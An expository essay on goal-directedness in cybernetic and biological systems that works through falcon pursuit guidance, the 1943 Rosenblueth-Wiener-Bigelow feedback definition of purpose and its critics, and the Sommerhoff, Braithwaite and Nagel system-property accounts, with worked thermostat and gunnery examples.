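# Goal-directedness in cybernetic and adaptive systems, and whether goals can be explained without unactualized states

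## What a goal is, and why goals seem hard to explain

People call a system goal-directed when its behavior tends toward a particular state and adjusts to changing circumstances to reach or maintain that state. They describe people, other animals, organs, single cells and some machines this way. In the 1940s, researchers in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, began trying to define goal-directedness in physical terms. Philosophers of science have been revising and criticizing their proposals ever since.

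A falcon chasing a starling is a useful case to keep in mind. The starling swerves, the falcon turns after it, and from many different starting positions a successful chase ends the same way. Biologists model this steering with a rule from missile engineering called proportional navigation. In the form given in *Hawks steer attacks using a guidance system tuned for close pursuit* (2019), the rule is:

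turning rate at time t = N × (rotation rate of the line of sight at time t − τ)

The line of sight runs from attacker to target, N is a fixed number, and τ is a short delay. If the line of sight swings at 5 degrees per second and N is 3, the falcon turns at 15 degrees per second. If N is high enough, this turning slows the swing toward zero, and two bodies will collide if they keep closing while the line of sight between them no longer swings. Engineers have long built this rule into homing missiles. According to *Visual versus visual-inertial guidance in hawks pursuing terrestrial targets* (2023), it also closely models the steering of falcons, bats and robber flies, though a different rule fits blowflies and honeybees. *Attack behaviour in naive gyrfalcons is modelled by the same guidance law* (2021) reports that the missile rule fits even inexperienced gyrfalcons, with a lower N than for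 peregrines.

A heat-seeking missile does much the same with the hot exhaust of an aircraft. A thermostat compares the temperature of a room with a set point, the value chosen on its dial, and switches the heating on when the room is colder. In all three cases a measurement leads to a change, and the change alters the next measurement. *Physics-based simulations of aerial attacks by peregrine falcons* (2018) models the bird as such a loop, in which it estimates, with some visual error, how fast its line of sight to the prey is rotating, and then turns, which changes what it sees next. Engineers call this arrangement negative feedback when the change reduces a deviation. It is natural to describe all three behaviors by where they are heading, as when we say that the falcon turned left to catch the starling, or that the boiler came on to keep the room at 20 °C.

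A goal, or goal state, is the state that people take a system to be directed at reaching or keeping, whether or not that state ever holds. A function is what a part of a system is for, as pumping blood is what a heart is for. Goals and functions are easy to confuse. In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Okasha (2022) points out that we can sensibly ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is. When a behavior has both a goal and a function, the two can differ. Plankton move up and down during the day, and the philosopher Larry Wright argued that their goal is to keep the light around them constant, while the function of the movement is to keep their oxygen supply constant. Okasha thinks the movement more likely benefits plankton by helping them avoid predators, but its goal and function would still differ.

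A teleological explanation explains something by what it is for. Capraru says more briefly that teleology occurs when goals explain means. An explanation can be teleological without using the words "goal" or "function", as in "Bees huddle together in order to keep warm."

### Reaching a state and keeping it

The falcon has a goal of attainment, and the chase ends when it catches the starling. Temperature regulation in the human body has a goal of maintenance, which is to stay near 37 °C. The body is already near that temperature most of the time, and there is no moment at which regulation is finished.

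The biologist Ernst Mayr based his account of goal-directed processes on attainment. As Okasha describes it, such a process stops when it reaches its endpoint, as when a salmon arrives at its home stream or a bacterium reaches an area with more oxygen. The philosopher Ernest Nagel preferred an example of maintenance, the regulation that keeps human blood at about 90 percent water. Mayr also counted temperature regulation as goal-directed, but it fits his description badly because an animal regulates its temperature until it dies. The description would fit if each bout of shivering were a separate process with its own endpoint, but then whether a goal is one of attainment or of maintenance would depend partly on how finely one divides the behavior.

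Maintenance goals also involve unactualized states, though they may seem easier to explain because the goal state already holds. An unactualized state is a possible state of affairs that does not hold now and may never hold. The falcon's catch is unactualized for as long as the chase lasts. By contrast, a healthy body at 37 °C is in its goal state throughout. When maintenance succeeds, the unactualized state is the failure it prevents, such as the fall to 33 °C that a person avoids by shivering in the cold.

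### Three worries

"The falcon turned left in order to catch the starling" seems to explain a turn by a catch that comes seconds later. In a passage that Mayr quotes, the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite contrasts teleological explanations like this one, which can relate behavior to a goal still in the future, with ordinary causal explanations, in which the cause comes before its effect or at the same time. The difficulty is to explain how something that has not happened yet can make a difference now.

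Human action is commonly explained by intentions, which exist before the action begins. Someone walks to the shop, for example, because they already intend to buy milk. Okasha reports that Nagel saw the attraction of this explanation but rejected it as a general account, because a tadpole turning into a frog has no intentions. A thermostat has none either. Something else in the present must explain these cases, and it cannot do so by filling a gap in the physical causes, since according to *Mechanism and purpose* (2012), any naturalistic account of teleological explanation must be consistent with the completeness of mechanism. The falcon's steering rule looks promising because every quantity in it is present or, given the delay, slightly past.

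A second worry is that the goal may never come about. In an example from Big Questions Online's *Do We Need Purposes in Biology?*, a bird goes after a worm, but a cat eats the bird first, so the feeding that was supposed to explain the bird's behavior never happens. Tugby, in *Teleology* (2024), uses a similar case to answer the worry that a future goal would have to influence the present. A knife can have the function of cutting even if it never cuts anything, and a cutting that never occurs cannot influence the present. This is a good reply, but if the explanation works just as well when the goal is never reached, then reaching the goal does not explain the behavior in successful cases either, and one has to say what does. Tugby accepts that hard questions remain about what goal-directedness is, but denies that they concern backward causation.

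Goals are also hard to explain because ascribing one seems to bring in a norm, a standard by which something can succeed or fail, and it is hard to find such a standard among masses, charges and forces. A falcon that grabs empty air has missed, but a stone that rolls down a hillside and lodges against a tree has not missed anything, even if most stones on that hillside end up at the bottom. A thermostat whose sensor has stuck at 25 °C, so that the heating never comes on, follows the same physical laws as a working one, and a physicist could explain exactly what it does and why without saying that anything had gone wrong.

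Philosophers of biology know this problem mostly from the debate about functions. Tugby requires a theory of function to distinguish a thing that malfunctions from one that lacks the function, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised 2026) lists this among the standard requirements. Not everyone accepts it. Robert Cummins explains functions by what parts contribute to the capacities of a whole, and on his view a heart that can't circulate enough blood because of a hole simply lacks that function. Someone could likewise say that the stuck thermostat no longer has a goal. Whether missing a goal is also bad for the system is a separate question.

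### Mayr's list

Biologists have had other reasons to distrust teleology. Mayr's 1988 book *Toward a New Philosophy of Biology* contains a list of four traditional objections, which Junger (1993), in *A Selection of Passages from Ernst Mayr*, reproduces:

- Teleological statements commit science to theological or metaphysical doctrines that nobody can verify.
- They give living things a kind of explanation that does not apply to inanimate nature, which looks like a rejection of physics and chemistry.
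- They make future goals the causes of current events.
- They are anthropomorphic, because they credit organs and lower forms of life with human qualities such as intention.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy loosely paraphrases Mayr's list of complaints about teleological claims. The complaints are that these claims invoke a special life force, require backward causation, conflict with mechanistic explanation, and attribute mind where there is none. The encyclopedia adds a fifth complaint, from Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff, that teleological claims are not empirically testable.

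The list had grown to six assertions by the time Mayr (1992) rejected them all in *The Idea of Teleology*. The two additions were that teleological explanations must qualify as laws, and that a goal and an endpoint are the same thing. He was surely right to reject the second, because a rainstorm ends when it stops raining, but stopping is not its goal.

The objections about life forces and minds are much weaker for machines, since nobody thinks a missile has either. According to Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, the behaviorist psychologist Clark Hull saw thinking in terms of robots as a way to avoid drifting toward vitalism, the doctrine that living things need a special force.

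Of the three worries above, only the one about the future appears on Mayr's lists. He answered that a program, such as the genetic one, exists before the behavior starts and guides it. One might extend this answer to goals that fail, since a program can specify an endpoint that the organism never reaches. But one would then have to explain what makes a stretch of DNA specify one endpoint rather than another.

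### What "appealing to unactualized states" can mean

Critics of teleology often complain that it appeals to states that do not exist. The complaint runs together at least three claims:

- (a) An unactualized state causes the behavior.
- (b) Whether a system has a goal depends on what it would do in circumstances that do not arise.
- (c) To name the goal is to mention a state that may never hold.

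Suppose the starling gets away. Claim (a) would mean that the catch, which never happened, pulled the falcon through the air. Hardly anyone believes this. Claim (c) is close to undeniable, since anyone who says "it was trying to catch the starling" mentions a catch. This need not be a problem by itself, because weather forecasters also mention rain that may not fall.

Most of the difficulty lies in claim (b). The falcon flew one particular curve. Its flight seems to have been a pursuit of the starling, and not just a flight along that curve, because the falcon would have flown a different curve if the starling had swerved the other way. The starling did not swerve the other way, so this account of what it is for the falcon to have this goal includes a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened.

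Showing that the steering rule produces every turn from present and past angles refutes (a) but leaves (b) and (c) open. Fragility shows more clearly that (b) and (c) can hold without (a). Nobody thinks that a shattering that never happens causes anything in an unbroken glass. Yet to call the glass fragile is to mention breaking, as in (b), and whether it is fragile seems to depend on what it would do if someone dropped it, as in (c). If (b) and (c) are faults, goals share them with fragility and solubility.

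Even so, (b) may still be a problem, because something has to make the counterfactual about the other swerve true. If only the falcon's goal of catching the starling can do that, the account is circular, and Tugby thinks reductive accounts are in real danger of this. So whether goals can be explained without unactualized states depends on which of the three claims one is trying to avoid.

### Whose goal it is

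The falcon and the missile may steer alike, but people built and fired the missile. A derived goal comes from a system's designer or user, while an intrinsic goal is supposed to be the system's own. Nahas traces this contrast to Aristotle and Kant. A knife gets its purpose from whoever makes or uses it, while an organism grows and reproduces through its own activity.

Mayr made a similar argument against the cyberneticians. He argued that the person who sets the thermostat determines the temperature of the house, and the naval officer who releases the torpedo determines which ship it will head for. Feedback, in his view, only improves the precision. He was right about where these goals came from, but his argument is in tension with his view that a process can be goal-directed whether its program arose by slow selection, a lucky mutation or individual learning. If history does not matter there,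 it is hard to see why it should matter who turned the dial, since the dial is now at 20 °C and that setting governs what the device does.

What a machine does can also differ from what its designer wanted. Tugby cites Rosenblueth and Wiener, two founders of cybernetics, for the case of a weapon that ends up pursuing targets its makers never intended, just as persistently as the intended ones. For them, a machine's goal was intrinsic in the sense that it depends on how the machine works now. Nahas uses the word in a stronger sense. On his view, a goal needs an agent whose goal it is, and the purposes of artifacts presuppose the agents who make and use them. In *What's at Stake in the Debate over Naturalizing Teleology?*, Nahas and Sachs describe one physical difference that might support this stronger sense. Human labor keeps machines in repair, whereas living things use energy to rebuild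 their own organization. A missile can therefore have an intrinsic goal in the cyberneticians' sense but not in Nahas's.

### Before 1943

Aristotle explained the development of living things by ends within them, and the physician Galen explained the parts of the body by their uses. Galen's approach to anatomy largely dominated medicine until the seventeenth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Mechanists and vitalists then argued over whether physics could account for the organization of living things, and Darwin's theory of natural selection explained how organs could come to suit their uses without a designer. Nahas recounts that by the 1930s the physiologist Walter Cannon was working on homeostasis, the body's regulation of its internal conditions, and psychologists such as Edward Tolman were looking for purpose in behavior. Cannon's colleague Arturo Rosenblueth,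 with Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow, extended this idea of purpose to machines in 1943.

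## Negative feedback as a definition of purpose

During the Second World War, Wiener and Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it. The device was not a success, as Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behavior as narrowing the gap between the current state and an intended one. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) built this idea into a classification of behavior that covers both machines and animals.

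Nahas points out that Wiener had known the philosophers Ralph Barton Perry and Edwin Holt at Harvard, and that both had already treated purpose as a feature of behavior and compared organisms with machines such as thermostats. The 1943 paper added a definition of purpose in terms of feedback.

### The classification

Rosenblueth and colleagues begin with a "behavioristic" method, which relates an object's outputs to its inputs and ignores how the object works inside. An output is any change the object produces in its surroundings, and an input is any outside event that changes the object. They contrast behavioristic study with "functional" study, which examines internal organization. ("Functional" here does not refer to what a part is for.) They define behavior as any change of an object with respect to its surroundings. Because this covers nearly everything, they divide behavior into classes.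 Each division below applies only to behavior that meets the criterion above it.

| Division | Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active or passive | Does the energy of the output come from the object itself? | A running cat | A thrown stone, a soaring bird |
| Purposeful or purposeless | May we interpret the behavior as directed to a goal? | A target-seeking torpedo | A clock, a roulette wheel |
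| With or without feedback | Do signals from the goal modify the behavior while it is under way? | A machine steering toward a moving light | A snake striking at a frog |
| Predictive or not | Does the behavior extrapolate the target's path? | A cat running to where a mouse will be | An amoeba following a source |

Rosenblueth and colleagues call behavior purposeful if it "may be interpreted" as directed at a goal, which is a final condition in which the object reaches a "definite correlation in time or in space" with some other object or event. They admit that "may be interpreted" is vague, and defend the idea of purpose with the example of voluntary action. Someone who decides to drink from a glass selects that purpose, and the movements follow without the person commanding particular muscles to contract by particular amounts. They conclude that the purpose of a voluntary act is a physiological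 fact. Even if that is true of people, it does not help much with torpedoes, which make no voluntary choices. For machines, they distinguish what people use a machine for from how it performs. A clock serves a purpose, but its hands are not moving toward any final position. A gun can be used to hit a target, but it can also be fired at random. They call a target-seeking torpedo, however, "intrinsically purposeful".

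Engineers used the word "feedback" in two senses. In one, a device such as an amplifier returns part of its output to its input with the same sign, which adds to the signal without correcting it. In the other, the remaining error controls the behavior. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) relies on the second sense and reserves the word "teleological" for purposeful behavior controlled in this way.

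The snake is therefore purposeful but not teleological, because its strike is so fast that nerve impulses starting in the eye could not reach the muscles in time to change it. Yet the same passage says that all purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feedback, because some signals from the goal are necessary at some time. Nahas suggests reconciling the two statements by saying that a signal from the prey starts the strike, whereas in teleological behavior the signals keep coming. This works for the snake, which sees the frog before it strikes, but not for another of the paper's examples, a machine set to hit a luminous object although it is insensitive to light. That machine never receives a signal from the object; only whoever aimed it saw the object.

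Rosenblueth and colleagues rank predictions by order. A cat needs to extrapolate only the path of the mouse, but someone who throws a stone at a moving target has to foresee the path of the stone as well. They put archery higher still, and suggest that people may differ from other mammals partly in the orders they can reach. The senses also limit prediction. A bloodhound on a trail does not predict, they say, because smell gives it only spatial information. The falcon's steering rule contains no estimate of any future position, yet a falcon that follows it heads for the point where the starling will be if it flies steadily on. From outside, the falcon seems to extrapolate, so judging prediction from outputs alone can mislead.

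The paper's treatment of causes is brief and rather opaque. It states only that purposefulness is independent of causality, "initial or final". Nahas considers several readings and prefers one in which causes belong to the functional study of a system and purposes to the behavioristic study. *The Engineering of Purpose* gives a simpler reading, in which present causes have present effects and the causation runs in a circle. The 1943 paper's notion of purpose must be broader than this, because the snake's strike has no such circle. Circular causation is still the more useful idea, and a thermostat shows how it works.

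### A thermostat with numbers

Many household thermostats switch the heating fully on or fully off. The arithmetic is easier for one that supplies heat in proportion to the error. Let T be the temperature of the room, T_out the temperature outside and T_set the set point. Then:

heat lost = k(T − T_out)

heat supplied = g(T_set − T)

Here k says how leaky the room is, and g says how strongly the heating responds to each degree of error. The room stops warming or cooling when the two quantities are equal, which happens at

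T = (k·T_out + g·T_set) / (k + g)

If k = 1, g = 9 and the set point is 20 °C, the room settles at 180/10 = 18 °C when it is 0 °C outside. It then loses 18 units of heat, and the heater supplies 9 × 2 = 18. When it is −10 °C outside, the room settles at 17 °C, losing and gaining 27 units. Feedback therefore limits the effect of a ten-degree drop outside to one degree. A heater stuck at 18 units would also hold the room at 18 °C in the milder weather, but the room would fall to 8 °C when it is −10 °C outside.

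The room never reaches 20 °C as long as it is colder than that outside. At 20 °C there would be no error, so the heating would supply nothing, and the room would still be losing heat. Raising g to 99 brings the room to 19.8 °C in the milder weather, but no finite value of g closes the gap. (Engineers can close it by making the heating depend also on the error accumulated over time.)

So the heating works against departures from a temperature that the room never has. It can do this because T_set in the equation stands for the current position of a dial. A toilet tank, the main example in *The Engineering of Purpose*, works on the same principle without electronics. A float rises with the water and closes the inlet valve, and moving the float along the link that joins it to the valve changes the level at which the water stops. Ktesibios, a barber and mechanic in Alexandria, kept the water in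 a clock at a constant level in much the same way in the third century BC.

The goal also cannot be read off the state in which a system ends up. If the goal were the final state, this thermostat would have a goal of 18 °C in mild weather and 17 °C in a frost, although nobody had touched the dial. It is more natural to say that the goal is 20 °C throughout, as set on the dial. But the dial isn't a perfect guide either. A householder who knows that the room settles below the set point, and wants 20 °C indoors when it is freezing outside, will turn the dial to about 22.2 °C. The room then settles at 20 °C, which is the householder's goal, while the thermostat's goal is 22.2 °C.

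### Overcorrection

Feedback can also drive a system away from its goal. Suppose that a controller corrects a fraction a of the error at each step. The error that remains is (1 − a) times the old one. Starting from an error of 1:

| a | Successive errors | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.25 | The error shrinks |
| 1.5 | 1, −0.5, 0.25 | It overshoots, but still shrinks |
| 2.5 | 1, −1.5, 2.25 | It overshoots and grows |

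The error shrinks whenever a lies between 0 and 2. With a = 2.5, every correction goes in the right direction but is so large that the error grows. Delay often causes similar overcorrection, as when someone in a slow shower keeps turning the tap because the hot water has not arrived yet.

Rosenblueth and colleagues imagine a machine that chases a moving light. It turns too far, which produces an even stronger signal to turn back, so it misses the light in wider and wider swings. They found the same pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in controlling movement. Such a patient shows no obvious trouble at rest, but when the patient tries to carry a glass of water from a table to the mouth, the hand swings more and more widely as it gets closer, and the water spills. Nahas quotes a recollection in which Wiener asks Rosenblueth whether any such condition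 exists, and Rosenblueth immediately answers that it does and is called purpose tremor.

From this they suggested that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback involved in purposeful movement. This is probably the paper's best argument for its approach, because a fact about machines led them to a specific hypothesis that physiologists could test. The similarity between the two kinds of swinging does little to test that hypothesis, because things can oscillate for many reasons.

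The patient's case also poses a problem for the definition. According to the paper, badly damped feedback turns positive at certain frequencies, and teleological behavior requires negative feedback. Strictly, then, the hand's movement stops being teleological as the swings grow. But the patient is still trying to drink, and the paper's statement that the purpose "will not be fulfilled" implies that there is one. One could answer that the patient still corrects errors in other ways, perhaps by putting the glass down and asking for a straw. That seems right, but it means looking for the goal in a longer stretch of behavior than the failed movement.

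### Taylor's objections and the reply

In 1950 the philosopher Richard Taylor attacked the paper. Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950) replied in the same journal volume with *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. They complained that there seemed to be little in their paper to which he did not "emphatically object", and listed his targets, from the definition of behavior to the claim that a system may reach a final condition.

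Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, correctly notes that if behavior is any change with respect to the surroundings, a perfectly static object among moving ones is behaving. This is one of the minor objections. A boulder in a stream supplies no energy of its own, so the first division already classes it as passive.

His objection to the definition of purpose is more serious. Its steps are roughly these:

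1. Behavior is purposeful if we may interpret it as directed to a final condition in which the object has a definite correlation with something else.
2. The paper gives "correlation" no special meaning, and ordinarily two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relation.
3. Whatever an object does, it ends up in some such relation to something.
4. So we may interpret any behavior as purposeful, and the definition excludes nothing.

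In *A kibernetikai „belső cél" fogalom filozófiai tartalmáról*, a Hungarian article on the cybernetic idea of an internal goal, Rózsahegyi (1969) gives the example of a wall clock that has stopped at eleven. Its hands have reached a final position, but surely they were not heading for it. Rózsahegyi defends the cyberneticians by arguing that the final condition has to play a part in how the behavior works, and eleven o'clock played no part in how the clock ran. This blocks the step from 3 to 4, because "directed to" now has to mean more than "ends in". Feedback can supply the extra meaning, since the torpedo turns if the ship moves. But that explanation is not available for purposeful behavior without feedback, and there Taylor's objection still seems good.

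Rosenblueth and Wiener's reply made the problem worse in one respect. Nahas reports that it allowed for passive purposeful behavior, with a compass and a weighted roulette wheel as examples. In 1943 they had used an ordinary roulette wheel as their model of purposelessness. A weighted one tends to stop in the same place, but if that is enough for a purpose, then purposes are very common, and only feedback distinguishes torpedoes from weighted roulette wheels.

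Taylor also doubted that anyone could pick out the goal of an inanimate thing without tacitly bringing in human purposes. The doubt can be spelled out as an argument:

1. A torpedo's run has many results. It hits a ship, makes a noise and uses up fuel.
2. To say that the torpedo has a goal, we have to select one of these results.
3. We select the hit because hitting ships is what people want torpedoes for.
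4. So the goal belongs to the people and not to the torpedo.

Rosenblueth and Wiener, by contrast, held that the designer's aims are irrelevant, and their example of a weapon with unintended targets illustrates this well. Suppose a torpedo turns back toward the submarine that fired it. The submarine's position helps predict the torpedo's next turn, but the designer's intention to sink enemy ships does not. This shows that a machine's goal need not match what its designer wanted. It does not fully answer step 3, though. People might still single out the hit, intended or not, because hits matter to them in a way that noise does not.

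A better answer to step 3 is to interfere with the torpedo and see what it corrects for. It changes course if the target moves, but does nothing to restore its noise if someone muffles its propeller. This test picks out one result without relying on what anybody wants. Rózsahegyi draws a similar contrast between a torpedo and a hunting rifle, which works the same way whether or not the bullet hits anything, but still thinks that human aims are needed to explain what an automaton's goal is, since people built the structure that leads to it. Like Mayr's argument about the thermostat, this bears more on where the goal came from than on which goal the torpedo now has. Other critics, including the philosopher Hans Jonas, objected that cybernetics leaves out the agent who is supposed to have the goal.

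In a passage quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*, Rosenblueth and Wiener also imagined a car following a man along a road to run him down. They asked whether the analysis of the car's behavior would differ if sense organs and controls steered it instead of a human driver. The analysis of the steering need not differ. But Taylor thought that having a purpose involves a desire and a belief, and these might show in behavior other than steering. A driver who learned that this was the wrong man might brake, but the automatic car would do so only if its sensors and controls could also detect the mistake, and we can't tell from the chase whether they can.

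The exchange left it unclear what a goal is. The 1943 paper says both that signals come from the goal and that the goal is a final condition. A ship can give off sound, but a collision with the ship that has not happened yet cannot. Rózsahegyi takes this difficulty from the philosopher Israel Scheffler, who concluded that the goal must be the target object. Several of the cyberneticians' examples fit Scheffler's reading, such as the sound source that a torpedo homes in on and the rabbit that a mechanical dog chases. But the cyberneticians also said that a machine could have the goal of seeking light or avoiding it. The light is the same in both cases, so the goal has to be a relation to the light, such as being near it or far from it.

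The phrase "signals from the goal" has to be dropped from the account of the final condition, because a thermostat receives no signals from 20 °C. It has only a reading of the room's current temperature and the setting on its dial. Signals may come from a target that exists, but not from one that is missing.

### Whether feedback is necessary or sufficient

Feedback explains how a system can keep moving toward a state it is not in, and also some of the ways it can fall short, like the room stuck at 18 °C and the swinging hand. As with the falcon's steering rule, the explanation still involves counterfactuals. According to the equation, the room would settle at 17 °C if it were −10 °C outside, even in a winter when it never gets that cold. But this is true because of how leaky the room is now and how its heating now responds.

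Feedback does not seem to be necessary for having a goal. The snake's strike suggests this, but a different heating system shows it more clearly. Suppose the system has a thermometer outdoors but none indoors, and supplies k(20 − T_out) units of heat. With k = 1, it supplies 20 units when it is 0 °C outside and 30 when it is −10 °C. The room stays at exactly 20 °C in both cases, which is more accurate than the feedback thermostat. Engineers call this feedforward, because the system responds to the disturbance itself, before an error appears in the room.

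The system without feedback copes badly when someone opens a window. If this doubles the room's leakiness from 1 to 2 and the system keeps supplying heat as if it were still 1, then at 0 °C outside the room falls from 20 °C to 10 °C. With the feedback thermostat, it falls only from 18 °C to about 16.4 °C. Feedback can deal with a disturbance that nobody foresaw, as long as it affects what the sensor measures. This is a large practical advantage, but it is hard to see why only systems that have it should count as having goals.

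A defender of the definition could say that feedback must have played a part earlier. Somebody had to check the indoor temperature to calibrate the outdoor system, and learning or natural selection may have tuned the snake's strike. That might save the claim that goals require feedback at some point, but it places the feedback in the system's past, and the 1943 paper was meant to classify behavior by what the object does now.

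Whether negative feedback is sufficient for purpose depends on how one defines feedback. Taylor restates it as an arrangement in which the effects of an object's behavior act back on the object to oppose whatever it is doing. A falling raindrop fits this definition, because air resistance increases as the drop speeds up and opposes further acceleration until the drop falls at a steady speed. Hardly anyone would say that the drop was aiming at that speed. One could exclude the raindrop by requiring a sensor and a set point, but checking for those means looking inside the object, which the behavioristic method was meant to avoid. Even then there are awkward cases, such as the float in a toilet tank, which is simply lifted by the water and does not compare two readings.

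Rosenblueth and colleagues can also exclude the raindrop because they define feedback by the error "with reference to a relatively specific goal". But then we have to know the goal before we can say whether there is feedback, so feedback cannot explain what it is to have a goal. Others tried to define goal-direction or purpose without using either term, and *A Cybernetic Analysis of Goal-Directedness* (1976) names Braithwaite, Nagel and the theorist Gerd Sommerhoff among them.

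## Plasticity and persistence as the marks of a goal-directed system

A heating system can keep a room at much the same temperature in different weather, with or without feedback, if the heating changes with the weather. Beginning with Sommerhoff in 1950, several theorists tried to define goal-directedness by this kind of pattern, leaving open which mechanism produces it.

Nagel called this the "system-property" view in his 1977 Dewey Lectures, though he had defended much the same approach in 1961, as Suppes (2012) recounts in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*. On this view, a system is goal-directed if it has a certain organization now, whatever its history. Tugby (2024) notes in *The property of goal-directedness* that even a system that came about by accident could arguably have a goal.

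The biologist E. S. Russell described the pattern in 1945 as including "the use of alternative means towards the same end". This fits a hunting falcon well, but "end" is one of the words that need explaining. Sommerhoff, Braithwaite and Nagel each tried to describe the pattern without such words.

### Sommerhoff's directive correlation

Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950) starts from the idea that a response can be appropriate to a situation. Wallenmaier (1973), in *An Explication of the Physiological Concept of Function*, quotes the definition with which Sommerhoff made this idea precise. It involves four things:

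- C, a variable at an early time t0, which Sommerhoff called the "coenetic variable"
- E, the state of the environment at a later time t1
- R, the response, also at t1
- G, an outcome at a still later time t2

The response R is directively correlated with E, with respect to G, if there is a set of possible values of C such that, in the circumstances:

1. Any change of C within the set changes both E and R.
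2. Every pair of E and R that results from the same value of C leads to G, including the actual pair. A pair that combines the environment from one case with the response from another does not.

Wiener and Bigelow had tried to build their predictor for anti-aircraft guns. Suppose an aircraft flies in a straight line over a lighthouse at speed v, and a gun's tracking equipment measures v. The gun fires two seconds later, and for simplicity the shell always takes four seconds to arrive. The aircraft is 2v past the lighthouse when the gun fires and 6v past it when the shell arrives, so the gun has to aim at the second point.

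| Speed over the lighthouse (C) | Position of the aircraft when the gun fires (E) | Point at which the gun aims (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 80 m/s | 160 m past | 480 m past |
| 100 m/s | 200 m past | 600 m past |
| 120 m/s | 240 m past | 720 m past |

Every row ends in a hit, but if the gun aimed at 480 m when the aircraft was flying at 100 m/s, the shell would arrive 120 m behind it. A gun that always aimed at 600 m would also hit that aircraft, but it fails condition 1 because its aim does not vary with the aircraft's speed. This difference between two guns that produce the same hit is a useful answer to Taylor's complaint that whatever an object does, it ends up in some relation to something.

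Nothing corrects the shell in flight, so this kind of gun gets no feedback from its errors. Its aim suits the aircraft's position because both depend on the aircraft's speed over the lighthouse. The heating system with the outdoor thermometer meets the definition in the same way, because the outdoor temperature determines both how fast the room loses heat and how much heat the system supplies. So does the snake, because the frog's position a moment earlier determines both where the frog is and where the snake strikes. Wallenmaier adds the example of sweating. Hotter surroundings both warm the body and make it sweat more, and its internal temperature stays normal.

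Condition 2 is too strict. If a shell can bring down an aircraft by bursting within 20 m of it, then an aim of 610 m would do as well as 600 m. The condition would have to group together aims that differ too little to matter, and do the same for speeds. This change seems harmless, and the definition was influential even without it. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby rewrote the definition in set theory in 1958, according to *Directive correlation (Sommerhoff)*, an index page to his journal, and Nagel acknowledged that he owed much to it.

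### Braithwaite's variancy

In *Scientific Explanation* (1953), Braithwaite considered a chain of events in a system. The system's initial state and the conditions in its surroundings, which he called field conditions, together determine how the chain goes. Its variancy with respect to an outcome G is the set of field conditions under which it ends in G:

variancy = { f : starting from state s under field conditions f, the system's behavior ends in G }

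The plasticity of the behavior is the size of this set. If the set has only one member, the behavior is not plastic. *Teleology* also points out that Braithwaite's "initial positions" can be different environments, not just different places in the same one.

The thermostat with g = 9 and the system with the outdoor thermometer show how this works, alongside a broken heater that always supplies 18 units. Let the temperature outside be 0 °C or −10 °C, and let the window be shut or open. The room settles at these temperatures:

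| Outside | Window | Thermostat | Outdoor thermometer | Broken heater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C | shut | 18 °C | 20 °C | 18 °C |
| −10 °C | shut | 17 °C | 20 °C | 8 °C |
| 0 °C | open | 16.4 °C | 10 °C | 9 °C |
| −10 °C | open | 14.5 °C | 5 °C | −1 °C |

If G is a room of at least 16 °C, the variancies contain three, two and one conditions respectively. The broken heater produces a warm enough room only in mild weather with the window shut, and because its variancy contains just that one condition, it has no plasticity.

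The result changes if G is a room temperature within half a degree of 20 °C. The system with the outdoor thermometer still has a variancy of two, but the thermostat's variancy is empty, even though its dial is set to 20 °C. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* describes the systems approach as slightly more lenient, since it allows a system to oscillate around its goal or get ever closer to it. But a room that settles at 18 °C does neither. So if the goal is the temperature on the dial, we cannot always identify it from the size of the variancy.

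It is also unclear how to measure the size of a variancy. Counting conditions does not work, because there are infinitely many temperatures between −10 °C and 0 °C. If one variancy contains another, the system with the larger one is clearly more plastic. For example, when the goal is a room of at least 16 °C, the thermostat succeeds in every case where the outdoor thermometer does, and in one more. When neither variancy contains the other, someone has to decide how much weight to give an open window relative to an outdoor temperature of −10 °C.

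Braithwaite used variancies to explain how people predict behavior from goals. If every set of conditions that a system is likely to meet belongs to its variancy, one can predict that the system will reach G without knowing which conditions it will meet or what path it will take. One doesn't have to know the mechanism either, because past cases may show what the variancy includes. For example, someone who has seen a pigeon fly home in many different winds can reasonably expect it to return tonight.

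### Nagel's directively organized systems

Nagel's definition in *The Structure of Science* (1961) is about the parts of a system and how they compensate for one another. He supposes that a system S has three parts, A, B and C, whose states affect whether S is in a state G. There could be any number of parts, but three are enough to show the idea. Each part can take only the values that are physically possible for it. S is directively organized with respect to G during a period if, for any earlier time t0 and later time t1 in that period:

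1. S is in G at t0, when its parts have the values a0, b0 and c0.
2. There is a range K_A of other values that A might take. If A alone changed to any of these values, S would not be in G at t1. Nagel calls such a change a "primary variation".
3. For every value a in K_A, the change in A makes B and C change to exactly one pair of values, b and c, from the ranges K_B and K_C. These are "adaptive variations". If B and C alone had changed in this way, S would not be in G at t1 either.
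4. When all of these changes occur together, S is in G at t1.

The central requirement is that, for every a in K_A:

(a, b0, c0) is not a G-state

(a0, b, c) is not a G-state

(a, b, c) is a G-state

Wallenmaier illustrates this with a toy system of three parts, A, B and C, each of which can have the value 1, 2 or 3. The system is in a G-state when all three values are equal. Suppose it starts at (1, 1, 1) and A changes to 3. B and C must then both change to 3 to return the system to a G-state. If A had changed to 2 instead, they would have had to change to 2.

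Each disturbance needs its own compensating pair of values for B and C. If a single pair were enough for every disturbance, B and C would never have to adjust. A thermos flask is like this, because it keeps coffee hot by letting little heat out. Wallenmaier calls this "pseudo-self-regulation". Nagel's second condition excludes it by requiring a change in A that would by itself end G.

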